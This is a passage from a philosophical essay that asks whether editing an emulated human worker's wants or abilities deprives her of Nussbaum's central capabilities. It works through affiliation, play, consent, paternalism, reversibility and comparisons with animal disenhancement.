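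A long life isn't enough if somebody else can end it at will. Nussbaum adopts the term "capability security" from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who argue that people must be able to count on having a capability in the future. Her example is Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat who had left an abusive husband and depended on a loan from her brothers. They could have called it in at any time, so her opportunities became secure only when a women's organisation lent her the money instead. The firm can switch off the auditor as easily as the brothers could have called in the loan. After the wants edit she doesn't worry about this, except when she has accounts to finish. But Nussbaum treats security as objective, and says that a government could not provide it by bewitching people into feeling safe.

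Voting is difficult for a different reason. Nussbaum insists on equal votes, but Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly. A firm with ten thousand copies of the edited auditor, for instance, would control ten thousand votes for compulsory audits. Her capability to vote would threaten everyone else's capability to take part effectively in politics.

### Affiliation

Nussbaum divides affiliation into two parts. The first is living with and towards other people, through social interaction, imagination and concern. The second is having the social bases of self-respect, so that others treat one as a being of equal worth.

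An edit to the auditor's wants leaves her able to interact with people. She attends meetings, remembers names and congratulates a client on his new grandchild when doing so makes him more open about his invoices. An edit to her powers removes most of these abilities.

She can also still imagine other people's situations, and her work may improve this ability. To find a theft, she asks herself what a frightened bookkeeper with gambling debts would have done with the March receipts. Hanson suggests that emulations might go further and read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching areas of their brains into matching states. If her sister were an emulation too, the auditor could learn more exactly than any human sibling how her sister's fear before an operation felt. Knowing this still wouldn't upset her, just as confidence tricksters can understand people very well without caring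 about them.

The wants edit removes the auditor's concern for other people. Nussbaum writes of *showing* concern, which normally implies having it, though a lawyer for the firm might take the word literally and point out that the auditor shows plenty of concern on the telephone. The fifth item on the list explicitly includes feelings, since it covers the ability to love those who love and care for us, and to grieve at their absence. If her sister died, the auditor would write a good letter of condolence to her brother-in-law and return to work without grieving.

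The powers edit leaves the auditor's concern for her sister intact but takes away abilities she needs to help. She dreads her sister's operation but can't follow what the surgeon has said about it or find the words to comfort her sister. She suffers more than she would after a wants edit, so anyone judging by happiness would think her worse off. By Nussbaum's standard she falls short after either edit, because friendship needs both concern and some way of acting on it.

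The part of affiliation that concerns respect depends mainly on how others treat the auditor, so she could have it after either edit. Respect is also an exception to the rule that people may choose not to use their capabilities. Nussbaum imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, which they can pay back to buy respectful treatment, and humiliates anyone who keeps it. She thinks this is unacceptable because governments must respect people whether or not they ask for it. The firm therefore can't excuse rudeness to the auditor on the grounds that she doesn't mind. Hanson expects spurs to be invisible in a virtual workplace unless someone asks to see them. A firm that hid its lowliest workers would have trouble claiming to treat them as equals, even if none of them wished to be seen.

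Wolff and de-Shalit also use the term "corrosive disadvantage" for a deprivation that does particular damage in other areas of life. Nussbaum's example is Vasanti, whose husband's violence harmed her health, her friendships and her ability to plan. Wolff and de-Shalit think affiliation, by contrast, promotes other capabilities. The wants edit is an extreme corrosive disadvantage because making the auditor unable to want anything but the task damages her emotions, affiliation, play, practical reason and concern for nature all at once.

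### Copies as company

A firm with one excellent auditor would have good reason to run many copies of her. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a "clan", and expects emulations to trust their clans more than we trust our families. The auditor might therefore spend her days among colleagues who share her childhood memories and her opinions. If cooperating with them counted as affiliation, the firm could provide affiliation at no extra cost.

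A person can be friends with her copy. Just after the copying, the auditor doesn't need to imagine her copy's situation, because it is almost exactly her own. A month later, one of them has audited a bankrupt shipping line and the other has uncovered a fraud at a cathedral, so they have plenty to tell each other. Identical twins are often close friends, and we treat their conversations as exchanges between two people.

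Someone who met only her own copies would still miss a good deal. Nussbaum writes of *various* forms of interaction, and other people are valuable partly because they notice things we would not. Hanson expects clans to discourage arguments among their members for the sake of unity, and he expects successful work teams to combine people with different information and styles of thinking. An unedited emulation who saw only her clan would be a little like a person who never left her family's farm. She would have real relationships, but perhaps not enough to reach an ample threshold.

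After a wants edit, the auditor's relationships are in doubt. Suppose a copy falls behind and she stays late to help. If she wants the accounts to be right, whoever checks them, she would be just as pleased if the firm deleted the slow copy and started a quicker one. If she wants to check the accounts *herself*, the copy is her rival for the most interesting files. They cooperate, but she doesn't care about the copy in either case, since a friend would not accept a replacement.

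The firm could also make its auditors fond of their fellow copies, since teams whose members like each other may work better. Such a worker would have some affiliation, but she would no longer want only her task. Her case suggests that the verdict on an edited worker is a matter of degree, and that each want the engineers leave in place may preserve some of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list.

If the firm keeps one copy of the auditor unedited, and that copy goes on playing the cello and ringing her sister, the firm might argue that the auditor's clan as a whole has lost nothing. Nussbaum rejects this way of counting because she holds that capabilities belong to individuals, and to groups only in a derivative sense. She observes that many poor people in Gujarat take pride in the state's development although they gain little from it themselves. Likewise, the edited copy gains nothing from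 the unedited copy's cello playing or calls to her sister.

### When work feels like play

The auditor enjoys checking accounts more than most people enjoy their holidays, so perhaps her work is also her play. This objection is stronger than it looks. The edit to her wants took away play because play involves wanting to do something for its own sake, but she does want to check accounts for its own sake. In this respect she is more like a child absorbed in a game than a professional footballer who would rather be at home.

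Nussbaum's reason for putting play on the list gives part of an answer. She points to women who do a full day's paid work and then all the housework and care at home. This "double day" keeps them from many other things on the list, including political activity, health and friendship. So one purpose of protecting play is to protect time outside work. If work counted as play for anyone who loved it, a hospital could satisfy its nurses' claim to leisure by hiring only nurses who love nursing, even though those nurses still have reason to want their evenings free.

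But the edited auditor has no use for free evenings, so this answer doesn't fully cover her. Nussbaum also holds that play and "the free expansion of the imaginative capacities" are part of what makes a human life worthwhile. Whether the auditor's work contains any of this depends on what the engineers made her want. If she loves the activity itself, she might play by inventing a fraud for a copy of herself to find, or by drawing up the annual accounts of Ali Baba's forty thieves. If she wants only that real companies' accounts should be correct, she will think such puzzles a waste of time. A firm that pays for results would presumably order the second kind of worker. Even she might laugh when a client records his yacht as office furniture, so the table leaves laughter in doubt.

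Suppose the firm did produce the worker who plays with her accounts. She would have the *functioning* of play, but it is doubtful that she would have the capability at an ample level. She has one game, can't take up another, and will never get bored and put this one down. Her devoted colleague may also find her work to be play, but the colleague could go swimming instead.

Stephens, in a University of Chicago dissertation, asks which capabilities a person gains or loses as work takes up more of their life. This is a useful way to test the objection. If the auditor's work were all the play she needed, raising her hours from eight to sixteen would double her play and take nothing from her. That holds for her satisfaction but not for the range of things she can enjoy, which was already down to one before her hours changed. Being an emulation doesn't explain this narrow range. Hanson's emulated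 workers spend perhaps twelve hours a day on the job, but they still have leisure in virtual places of great comfort and beauty.

### Working as a human being

One might expect the auditor to do well at least on the part of the list about work. Nussbaum places it under control over one's environment, alongside property rights, the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others, and freedom from unwarranted searches. She describes it as being able "to work as a human being", which involves exercising practical reason and entering into "meaningful relationships of mutual recognition" with other workers.

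Exercising practical reason at work could mean just having some discretion. A warehouse worker whose scanner dictates every step has almost none, while the edited auditor decides which invoices to examine and how, so on this reading she does better than a great many human workers. But Nussbaum uses the same term for the sixth item on her list, where it means much more than skill in choosing methods, and this stronger sense matters at work too. Suppose a client has drained its pension fund and disclosed this in a footnote that no pensioner will read, as the rules allow. An unedited auditor might decide that she can't sign the accounts, or might at least be troubled by signing them. The edited auditor signs once she has checked that the footnote is accurate.

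Mutual recognition also involves giving fellow workers' needs some weight of their own, not only working well with them. In a lecture, Nussbaum (2012) asked whether Vasanti could work on terms of mutual respect and equality with other workers. Suppose the auditor's unedited colleagues petition for shorter hours. She understands their reasons and could explain them fairly to the manager, but she opposes the petition because shorter hours mean fewer finished accounts. Their tiredness matters to her only when it causes mistakes.

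Her colleagues may also find it hard to recognise her. She never refuses overtime, so the firm can always judge them unfavourably against her. The edit therefore makes working life worse for unedited people too. Being an emulation does not in itself make affiliation harder. In the largest job markets Hanson describes, whole teams start work together, socialise mostly among themselves and retire together. Unedited members of such a team might know one another better than most office workers do.

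Many human jobs also fall short of Nussbaum's standard. The warehouse worker has neither discretion nor much chance to talk to anyone, but the fault is in the job, and he would have the capability in a better one. The auditor already has what many people would call a good job. She still falls short of the standard in her work, which is all she does, and a better job would not change that.

### The misanthrope and the Warrior

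So far the auditor has seemed to fall below the threshold in several areas. The firm might reply that she merely doesn't care for some items on the list, like many people whom Nussbaum is happy to leave alone.

Begon quotes several such people from an article by Eric Nelson, who uses them to argue that Nussbaum's list can't win general agreement. They include a misanthrope who sees no value in associating with other human beings and a Christian Scientist who rejects blood transfusions. Claassen and Düwell's Humourless Warrior likes to settle matters by force. He objects that Nussbaum protects laughter, which means nothing to him, and makes him help pay for other people's, but doesn't protect aggression, which comes to him naturally.

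The complaint about aggression is easier to answer. Nussbaum never claimed that every natural human ability deserves support. She says nobody would call a child "mutilated and deformed" because her upbringing had starved her capacity for cruelty, or because she had never learned to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head. The list contains abilities that someone has argued are valuable, and the Warrior can argue that aggression is one of them.

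The main reply to people who don't value an item on the list is that Nussbaum asks governments to provide capabilities, which nobody is obliged to use. In her words, "the choice is theirs". A misanthrope can live alone, and no official will make him socialize. The same reply applies to T. M. Scanlon's example of a man who would rather have help building a temple than enough to eat. Nussbaum could let him go hungry for his temple, though she would insist that a just society enable him both to eat and to build.

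The misanthrope can also agree to the list, as Hobbes could have despite his view of laughter. Begon thinks the misanthrope would threaten the agreement only if he thought that no reasonable person could find company essential, which is a much stranger view. As for the cost, citizens who respect one another as equals help pay for many things they don't use.

This is a good reply, but it assumes that the person has the capability and leaves it unused. One misanthrope might have lost his friends in a bitter lawsuit and avoided people ever since. If a neighbour kept leaving soup at his door, he might eventually ask her in. He has the capability for affiliation, so the reply applies to him. Another misanthrope might be unable to become fond of anyone, whatever they did for him. We can leave him in peace too, but it would be false to tell him that he is capable of affiliation and has chosen to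 go without it.

The Warrior resembles the second misanthrope because he can't find anything funny. But laughter is only one part of the capability for play. A man who likes fighting may well enjoy wrestling or war games, which would give him recreation, while the auditor has no such substitute.

The reply therefore covers the auditor only for the capabilities that survive the edit. After a wants edit she can still vote, own property, move about and study. She does these things only for the sake of the accounts, but that is no more a reason to interfere with her than with the man on the hill. The reply doesn't cover friendship, play or love, because she is no longer capable of them. After a powers edit it covers even less of her daily life, since she has lost the skills too.

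Anyone who thinks a capability is what a person would achieve if she wanted to will disagree, because on that view editing her wants removes none of her capabilities, and the auditor is as well placed as the first misanthrope. But Nussbaum's internal capabilities, which form part of every item on her list, include emotional capacities as well as skills. In *Creating Capabilities* she counts Vasanti's new self-confidence and freedom from fear among them. If a person can gain a capability by losing her fear, she can plausibly lose one by losing the power to grow fond of anyone.

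This also affects the remedy. Begon reports that Arneson also complains that capability theorists would oblige society to help people in ways that do them no good by their own standards. Capability theorists can accept this for the first misanthrope. A bus service to the village does him no good today, but he has the opportunity it provides. The same bus, a free evening and a welcoming sister would not give the edited auditor even the opportunity for friendship. To give her that, the firm would have to make it possible for her to want a friend.

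## Agreeing to the edit and being offered a reversal

Suppose instead that the firm asks the auditor first. It offers to pay for her sister's operation if she accepts a permanent edit to her wants, and gives her a month to decide. She reads the terms, talks them over with a lawyer and signs. Her consent answers the complaint that the firm interfered with her mind against her will, but it adds nothing to what she can do afterwards. She is as unable to care about a friend or reconsider her life as if the firm had edited her without asking.

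### Signing away a capability

Nussbaum usually leaves people free not to use their capabilities, but she is less willing to let them give capabilities up permanently. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she discusses adults who, apparently without coercion, want to "sign away a major capability in a permanent way", and thinks that interference will frequently be justified. Begon's doctoral thesis *Policy Without Paternalism* (2013), which criticises this view, lists her examples, including voluntary enslavement, drug use, female genital cutting and suicide by people with depression. Nussbaum would also keep the laws on helmets and seatbelts, and the regulation of sterilisation and risky medical procedures.

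Enslavement is the closest of these to the wants edit, although a slave can still want to leave. Nussbaum is also sometimes willing to promote affiliation and practical reason directly, and the wants edit removes both, so she would presumably stop the auditor from signing. That would be consistent with her view that people may ignore their capabilities, because the devoted colleague remains free to choose music each time she turns it down, whereas the auditor would be giving up that freedom.

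Begon doubts that Nussbaum is consistent. Nussbaum lets people take jobs that damage their health and have children who leave them little time to play. She seems to let people sacrifice a capability for aims she approves of but not for others, such as giving up one's autonomy to a partner. A defender could reply that parents eventually regain their time to play, but this doesn't cover a woman who chooses sterilisation at twenty and wants children at thirty-five. Begon thinks respecting people includes letting them make decisions they may later regard as mistakes.

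The auditor can no longer regret the edit, so she will never consider it a mistake. The firm could present this as an advantage over sterilisation. But regret sometimes leads people to undo a decision, or at least avoid repeating it, and the edit removes this means of correction along with the pain. A capability theorist need not agree with the firm, though someone who judges lives by satisfaction would have to.

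### Paternalism and the employer's interest

Critics call Nussbaum's position paternalist. Begon defines paternalism as interfering with someone for her own good because one distrusts her ability to look after it. Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, traces the problem to two conflicting aims of capability theorists. They want to avoid paternalism, which is a reason to give people capabilities and let them choose how to use them. They also want to avoid "fetishism", or valuing opportunities regardless of what people get out of them, which is a reason to care about functionings. Carter examines three accounts of how the two aims fit together, and argues that only a fourth, which values freedom regardless of its content, would avoid paternalism entirely.

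According to Begon, Carter would in practice give people cash as far as possible, to spend on whatever capability they like, instead of paying for, say, an operation that lets them walk. This leaves the auditor free to decide whether music matters, but it is less clear whether it leaves her free to agree to the edit. Someone who values freedom in general has reason both to respect her decision and to regret its result.

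Eric Nelson objects that the list takes sides between different views of a good life. He points out that people who think sex is sinful might have to help pay for somebody else's Viagra. Someone who believed that a life of undivided work was best could likewise object to a ban on the edit.

In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) says that a capability theory is paternalist to the extent that it promotes functionings instead of capabilities. Capability theorists usually reply that they would do this only in exceptional cases. Claassen sorts Nussbaum's exceptions into five categories, which he thinks a capability theory can hardly avoid. If he is right, the approach involves limited paternalism, and people should argue about where to allow it.

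A ban on the edit is hardly paternalist by Claassen's measure, because it protects the auditor's capabilities without forcing her to play or see her friends. The ban is paternalist by Begon's definition if the state imposes it because it thinks the auditor is a poor judge of her own good, but the state may have other reasons.

Begon looks for such reasons in the case of voluntary slavery. A slave permanently loses control of her life. But monks and nuns let a rule govern almost every moment of their day, some people choose irreversible sterilisation, and few of us would stop them. Begon thinks slavery is troubling because the master profits from it and keeps the slave from resuming an independent life. A state can therefore refuse to enforce slave contracts without distrusting the slave. Begon takes this argument from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who points out that a contract needs the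 community's help, and the community may decline to help one person exploit another.

Begon also doubts that many slaves would choose their situation freely. Masters gain by putting pressure on people, and people with few options may have to accept. Her example is a scheme that made unemployed people work unpaid to keep their benefits. She would therefore support a general ban in practice, although she thinks truly voluntary slavery would be permissible.

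The firm resembles the master because it profits from the edit, and the worry about pressure also applies. An emulation who earned little more than the cost of running her and then lost her job might have to choose between accepting the edit and ceasing to run.

But the state would achieve nothing by merely refusing to enforce the auditor's contract. A slave can run away, and Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, imagined how demoralising it would be to see citizens forced either to help keep slaves in misery or to break the law to help them escape. The edited auditor never tries to escape, because the engineers have made sure that she wants to stay, so the firm needs no help from courts or police. To stop the practice, the state would have to forbid the edit itself.

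Suppose, though, that a retired auditor who owns her own hardware pays engineers to make her want only to play the cello. She has no employer, so Begon's reasons for banning slavery don't apply. Begon would probably treat her like people who want surgeons to amputate a healthy limb. Begon would permit the amputation if they chose it voluntarily, and she sees less reason to doubt that they do because nobody stands to gain from it. Nussbaum would presumably still object, since the cellist can no longer have a friend or question her life. A capability theorist would find that the cellist and the edited auditor have lost much the same things. Whether the state should have stopped them is a separate question, and interference is easier to defend when there is an employer.

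### Temporary edits and stored copies

A temporary edit would be easier to accept. The auditor might agree to want only accounts during the busy months from January to March, with the engineers restoring her other wants on 1 April. Begon thinks Nussbaum's case for interfering is weakest when the loss is short, because someone who changes her mind can still recover the capability. Nussbaum would still prevent some short losses, such as those from alcohol, tobacco and dangerous medicines. The auditor could play and see her friends for nine months of the year, which may well be enough to meet Nussbaum's threshold. If the edit lasted eleven months of the year, the remaining month probably wouldn't be enough.

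The firm must not be able to extend the edit by asking her while she is under it. If it asks on 31 March whether she would like another three months, she will say yes, and she will say yes again in June, so her original signature could commit her for life. She should decide whether to renew only after the engineers have restored her. Even then, restoring her in April doesn't undo everything. If her sister died in February, the auditor will have to live with having sat through the funeral thinking about invoices.

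Since an emulation is a computer model, the engineers could also store a copy of the auditor from the day before the edit. The firm might then claim to have preserved her capabilities, but whether it has depends on what it would do with the copy.

It could run the stored copy alongside the edited auditor, but she would gain nothing from this, just as a sterile woman doesn't become fertile because her identical twin has children.

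It could instead delete the edited auditor and run the stored copy in her place. If this is only a kind of forgetting, as Hanson's emulations would think, the auditor would wake up with no memory of the time since the edit, and the restored capabilities would be hers. This is fairly easy to believe if she loses an afternoon. But if the edited auditor has spent twenty years training dozens of junior colleagues and exposing several frauds, deleting her looks more like killing one person to make room for another.

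Engineers could also compare the stored copy with the edited auditor and use it as a guide to repair her wants while leaving her memories in place. The same person would then have her capabilities back, so the copy, used this way, is more like a woman's own frozen eggs than like her fertile twin.

But a file in the firm's archive doesn't give her the capabilities now. Begon discusses an example of Robeyns's in which two spouses could each take a demanding job only if the other looks after the children. Begon suggests that people don't have an opportunity if it depends on someone else's choices in this way. The auditor's opportunity depends on the firm, which would have to keep the file, pay the engineers and agree to the repair. An independent trustee could keep the file more reliably, but somebody would still have to ask for the repair.

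### A cure she will never want

Suppose the repair is safe and free, and the auditor can have it whenever she asks. One could argue that she has the capabilities for play and friendship after all, since she can choose the repair and could then have friends.

Nussbaum seems open to this kind of argument. Begon reports that Nussbaum, in her work on disability, holds that nearly everyone could achieve the central functionings if public spaces were suitable. Where better spaces aren't enough, Nussbaum says society could cure a condition because it is good, and indeed important, for people to be able to function in these ways.

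The argument works reasonably well after a powers edit. The auditor misses her sister and her music, so she asks for the repair at once. Until the engineers finish, she is like someone who can't yet read but has a place on a course.

After a judgement edit, the argument depends on what she wanted when the engineers edited her. If she already valued being able to change her mind, she still does, and she will ask for that ability back. If she had never thought about it, no argument can now persuade her to ask.

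After a wants edit, the auditor understands the offer to reverse it perfectly and always declines, because a restored auditor would check fewer accounts. Many people turn down good things because they don't know about them. Nussbaum describes women who lived without clean water or electricity and didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme, they were far more discontented and protested to the local government, asking for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum expects people who have learned what the central capabilities are like to go on wanting them. The auditor doesn't lack that experience, since she remembers many years of affection for her sister, but the memories leave her indifferent.

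Still, before the repair was available, she couldn't have become fond of her sister again however sincerely she tried. Now she can try by going to the engineers, and that would work. Suppose the firm's largest client insists on auditors who have friends and hobbies. She accepts the repair for the sake of his accounts, and a month later she loves her sister as much as she ever did. So if her capabilities are whatever she would achieve by honestly trying, a repair on request gives her the capability for friendship.

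But the repair doesn't give her control over whether she has friends. She would accept it for a client's sake but never for her sister's. To accept it for the sake of anything but the accounts, she would need the capacity for practical reason that the repair is supposed to restore. A clinic for severe apathy would have the same problem if it treated only patients who applied on their own initiative.

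### Whether the offer insults her

Begon has a different objection to the argument from cures. Many asexual and autistic people reject the suggestion that their lives lack something good and important. One asexual person she quotes says "there's nothing to fix because we're not broken". Others would welcome treatment, and Begon doesn't object to offering it. She objects to the justification for the offer in Nussbaum's theory, which is that people need the chance to be rid of their condition if they are to live with dignity. Letting them decline doesn't remove the insult, since it only permits them to live a life that is undignified according to the theory. Nussbaum calls publicly ranking some people beneath others "expressive subordination", and Begon thinks Nussbaum would have to object to her own justification.

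Begon would give a different reason for the same offer. A state could tell an atheist that the opportunity for religious expression is essential to a dignified life, or that everyone should have the opportunity because religion is part of some reasonable people's idea of a good life. He has the same freedom either way, but he can accept the second reason without thinking less of his own life.

Part of this objection carries over to the auditor. An official who announced that the auditor's life fell short of human dignity would give her colleagues an excuse to look down on her, and the fact that she didn't mind would be no defence.

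But her case differs from that of asexual people, who know from living their lives, often under pressure to be different, that they can flourish without sexual desire. The firm ordered the auditor's contentment along with her diligence, so her report that nothing is missing is mainly evidence that the edit worked. And telling someone that she has lost something need not rank her beneath anyone, just as it doesn't insult a man whose hand was crushed by a factory machine to say that his employer owes him an operation.

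Suppose someone were born with the auditor's wants, through no employer's doing. Under the capability approach, which assesses what people can do, her life would lack the same things as the auditor's. But she would have no firm to blame, and telling her she needed a cure might well insult her. So part of the difference between the auditor and an asexual person is what the firm did to the auditor. A state could offer the auditor a reversal on the ground that the firm had closed off most of what people value and that she is entitled to the choice, without judging how much her present life is worth.

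### What the law could do

Lawmakers could forbid the edit, require firms to keep it reversible, offer edited workers a reversal or impose one on them.

Only a ban prevents the loss. It also protects workers from pressure to sign, which is hard to detect in individual cases. But it would be difficult to draft, because a general ban would stop very welcome edits, such as removing a craving for heroin, and would also stop the cellist who pays for her own edit. A narrower law could forbid employers to commission an edit that leaves someone with a single want. Begon's reasons for banning slavery support this version, since it is aimed at those who profit. However, it would miss the worker who has herself edited before applying for a job, knowing what firms will pay for. Neither version would help workers whom firms had already edited.

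Requiring firms to keep the edit reversible would resemble the exit clause that Begon considers adding to any permissible slave contract, perhaps with a penalty for using it. A firm could easily agree to this, because no worker will ask for a reversal after an edit that permanently changes what she wants. To have any effect, the law would need to set a date for the reversal. Engineers could, for example, restore every edited worker for one month a year and let her decide during that month whether to be edited again. The month would also let her practise skills that she might otherwise lose. But she would spend it knowing what she had missed, and some workers would find that very painful.

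Offering a reversal respects the worker's present wishes, and it would be enough for most people after a powers edit. After a wants edit it would achieve very little, and the firm could use her refusals as proof that she stays by choice. An official might persuade her by arguing that auditors with friends make fewer mistakes, which, if true, would be an honest appeal to the only thing she cares about. The official could also run the stored copy and ask the copy, who would be able to weigh the question. But the running copy would be another person, deciding about a life she didn't have to live.

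If a reversal were imposed, the restored worker could choose the edit again, whereas the edited worker will never choose to be restored for her own sake. Overruling her once might therefore give her more say over her life than always accepting her refusals. Nussbaum could also defend imposing the reversal as a way of promoting practical reason directly. But the engineers would again be changing the worker's mind without her consent, which was a large part of what the firm did wrong. Officials with the power to rewrite people's wants for their own good might be as dangerous as the firms.

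A forced reversal couldn't guarantee her a better life either. Nussbaum thinks a state can make people show concern for others by requiring them to pay taxes and obey the law. Begon replies that someone who pays reluctantly hasn't shown concern for anyone, and she doubts a state can compel affiliation at all. Engineers could restore the auditor's ability to love her sister, but by then her sister might no longer want a relationship with her.

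The case for imposing a reversal is strongest when the firm edited the worker without asking her. Her only reason for refusing is then a want that the firm gave her without permission, and it seems better to restore her once and let her choose than to leave her as she is. The case is weakest for the cellist who paid for her own edit. Restoring her by force would overrule both her earlier decision and her present wishes, and her loss of capabilities doesn't seem a good enough reason to do that. The auditor who signed to pay for her sister's operation falls between them, and much depends on whether she had any other way to find the money. In all these cases the worker has an unedited past that engineers could restore, which she would not have if they had edited the copy before first running her.

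## Whether anything was lost when the copy began life edited

Suppose that one Sunday night the firm copies the file that stores the auditor's mind and leaves the original alone. The engineers permanently edit the copy's wants and start it on Monday morning as a new employee. The original auditor wakes up as usual and plays her cello the next weekend. The new worker remembers the cello and the evening calls, because the file contained those memories, but she has never wanted to play or call anyone since the firm first ran her.

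Perhaps nobody has lost anything, though it would be natural to say that the edit robbed the new worker of friendship and play. People can only lose what they once had. The original still has her music and her sister, and the new worker never had them.

### Three comparisons

One could compare an edited worker with her own earlier self to find a loss, with Nussbaum's threshold to find a shortfall, or with what somebody could give her now to find a possible gain. In ordinary cases all three often occur together. A man who goes blind from an infection that surgeons could treat has lost his sight, falls below the threshold for health and could be given his sight back.

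Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector scores people's capability for friendship out of ten and sets the threshold at five. The auditor scores seven before any edit. A permanent edit to a worker's wants leaves her with a score of one, and engineers could bring her back up to seven.

| Comparison | Running emulation, edited midway | Copied file, edited before it first runs |
|---|---|---|
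| With her earlier self | A loss of 6 | No loss, if she began when the firm first ran her |
| With the threshold | A shortfall of 4 | A shortfall of 4 |
| With what engineers could give her now | A possible gain of 6 | A possible gain of 6 |

A loss need not produce a shortfall either. If an edit lowered a person's sociability from an exceptional ten to six, she would lose a great deal and still be above the threshold.

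Nussbaum's theory of justice relies on the threshold, and a person's claim to reach it doesn't depend on what she had before. Many of the people the approach was designed for have never had the capabilities they lack. A woman who never learned to read because her village has no school would have no claim to literacy if she had a claim only to what someone had taken from her.

### Who woke up on Monday

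Whether the new worker has lost anything depends on whether she is a new person or a continuation of the auditor. If she is a new person, she began on Monday, already edited, and had no earlier wants to lose. But one could also think that the auditor went to sleep on Sunday and woke up twice, once with her wants intact and once without them. The edited worker would then have loved her sister before Monday and lost the ability to love her.

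The difference between editing a running mind and editing a file is also smaller than it sounds. To edit a running emulation, the engineers would presumably pause her, change her stored state and start her again, which is what they do to the copy. If the firm deletes the original on Sunday night, after making the copy, the worker who starts on Monday is exactly like one edited in place. Yet if copying creates a new person, the auditor died and a stranger took her job, whereas if she survives copying, she lost friendship and play overnight. It would be strange if which of these happened depended on which storage device the engineers were working on.

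The threshold comparison doesn't depend on whether anything was lost. Whoever the worker is on Monday, she can't care about a friend for the friend's own sake, and she scores four points below the threshold.

### Blind hens

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem in farming. In the 1980s an experiment compared genetically blind chickens with sighted ones. According to Monsó and Hintze's *For their own good?*, the blind birds moved about less and interacted less with one another, so they were less prone to feather pecking and cannibalism. They also laid more and bigger eggs on less feed.

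The philosopher Paul Thompson uses the word "disenhancement" for reducing an animal's capacities so that it suffers less. Schultz-Bergin, in *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement*, explains Thompson's distinction between two methods. Scientists can "build up" a replacement for the animal from cells, as with lab-grown meat, or "dumb down" a complete animal by removing or disabling some capacity. The emulation equivalent of building up is ordinary accounting software, which has no mind that could object, while the edited auditor is a case of dumbing down.

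Thompson's problem is that most people think it wrong to reduce animals' capacities, while the obvious arguments support doing so. If suffering is what makes factory farming bad, an animal that suffers less in the same shed is an improvement. According to Valerie Racine's commentary on *Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement*, the philosopher Bernard Rollin thinks such changes are acceptable as long as the altered animals are no more likely to experience pain, suffering or other losses of welfare. Some theories of animal rights grant rights only to conscious beings, so they don't protect animals altered so far that they are no longer conscious.

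The closest proposal to a wants edit is Adam Shriver's, which would replace livestock with animals that feel pain without minding it. Schultz-Bergin reports that researchers have already produced such mice by disabling particular genes, though at the time of writing nobody had done it in other mammals. The mice still feel pain but do not mind it, just as the auditor still has her cello technique but has lost her interest in music.

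Clare Palmer's *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?* makes it harder still to say what is wrong. Palmer considers the common claim that breeding dogs with unavoidable health problems harms them. If harming an animal means making it worse off, the claim appears to be false, because a healthy puppy would have been a different dog and the bulldog's only alternative was not to exist. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The same reasoning applies to a hen whose blindness results from the choice of her parents. No sighted version of her was possible, so the breeder has neither harmed nor benefited her. Palmer acknowledges the still powerful intuition that something is wrong with such breeding.

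### Embryos, eggs and files

Palmer's reasoning applies only when the intervention determines which animal comes into existence. Monsó and Hintze imagine Wilbur, a pig whom engineers have modified so that he never has an unpleasant feeling. They deliberately avoid Palmer's reasoning by stipulating that the engineers modified him as an existing embryo. Wilbur would have existed anyway, so they can say that the modification took away something he would otherwise have had.

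A copied file is more like Wilbur's embryo than like a choice of parents, because it already specified one particular mind before the engineers edited it. It specified far more than an embryo does, including a character, a profession and thirty years of memories. If the firm had planned to run the copy unedited and then decided on Sunday evening to edit it, the new worker would have had friends without the edit. She is then worse off than she would have been, even if she has lost nothing she ever had.

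Suppose instead that the firm had no use for a second cellist and would have run the copy only with the edit. The edit then hasn't made the new worker worse off, because without it the firm would never have run her. If that settled whether she had a complaint, the firm could protect itself by adopting a policy of never running an unedited copy, and two workers with identical minds would have different claims because of the firm's plans.

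Engineers might also assemble a worker from parts of several people's brain scans. No earlier file would specify her, so she really would resemble the hen bred blind. She would have no earlier self and no alternative life, and she might enjoy every hour of her life. But if she couldn't care about anybody, she would fall as far below the threshold for friendship as the auditor edited midway. So a shortfall doesn't imply that anyone has lost anything or become worse off.

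### Dignity and normal functions

Some critics of disenhancement have tried to explain what is wrong with it without relying on loss. Ortiz, in *Beyond Welfare* (2004), rejects two common objections to Rollin, that removing capacities always reduces an animal's welfare and that it always violates the animal's integrity. Ortiz argues instead that respect for an animal's dignity gives us a reason not to engineer it in a way that stops it developing the normal functions of its species. This reason holds even if the change improves the animal's welfare, but stronger reasons can override it.

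This objection also applies fairly easily to the new worker. It compares an animal with its species instead of with its own past, so it holds even though she never had a friend. Friendship and play are normal functions for human beings, and an emulation, by assumption, thinks and feels as a human being does. Nussbaum's threshold works similarly but is harder to override, since Nussbaum wouldn't accept higher profits or a happier worker as a reason to leave someone below it.

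In *The Dignity of Diminished Animals* (2017), Schultz-Bergin gives two reasons why the dignity objection fails, one of which is that it doesn't apply to some of the most troubling cases. His examples include "animal microencephalic lumps", imagined creatures that would grow like normal animals but have no higher brain function. This is less of a problem for emulations. If the engineers removed every feeling from the auditor's file, only software would remain, and most people would find that less disturbing than the contented worker.

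The other reason is more serious. Schultz-Bergin thinks that, given how evolution works, what is normal for a species is only a rule of thumb for judging an animal's welfare. Sight, for example, is usually good for a hen, but in a crowded shed, where sighted hens peck one another, the rule may be wrong, and anyone who keeps applying it is biased. The firm could say the same of Nussbaum's list. Friendship is usually good for people because they want it and are lonely without it, but the engineers carefully designed the new worker to be an exception.

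A capability theorist can reply that whether the worker is an exception to the list depends on what welfare means. If it means how a life feels, she may be an exception, but the theorist never meant the list as a guide to welfare in that sense. If welfare includes having friends, she isn't an exception. This reply works only if friendship is on the list for some better reason than being normal. Nussbaum's early work, as Begon describes it, supplies one. Nussbaum drew up the list by asking which things are so important that we wouldn't count a life as human without them. She thought that people could answer only by examining human history and experience from the inside and testing their answers in discussion with others. So the list doesn't depend on evolution, though it does depend on the judgement of beings who want friends.

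### Blaming the system

Schultz-Bergin shares the intuition that diminishing animals is wrong, and suggests that an approach based on historical injustices might justify this intuition without appealing to species norms. That approach seems promising for emulations too, because a firm can't make an edited copy without somebody to copy. If the firm copied the auditor without her permission, it wronged her, even if it took nothing from the new worker.

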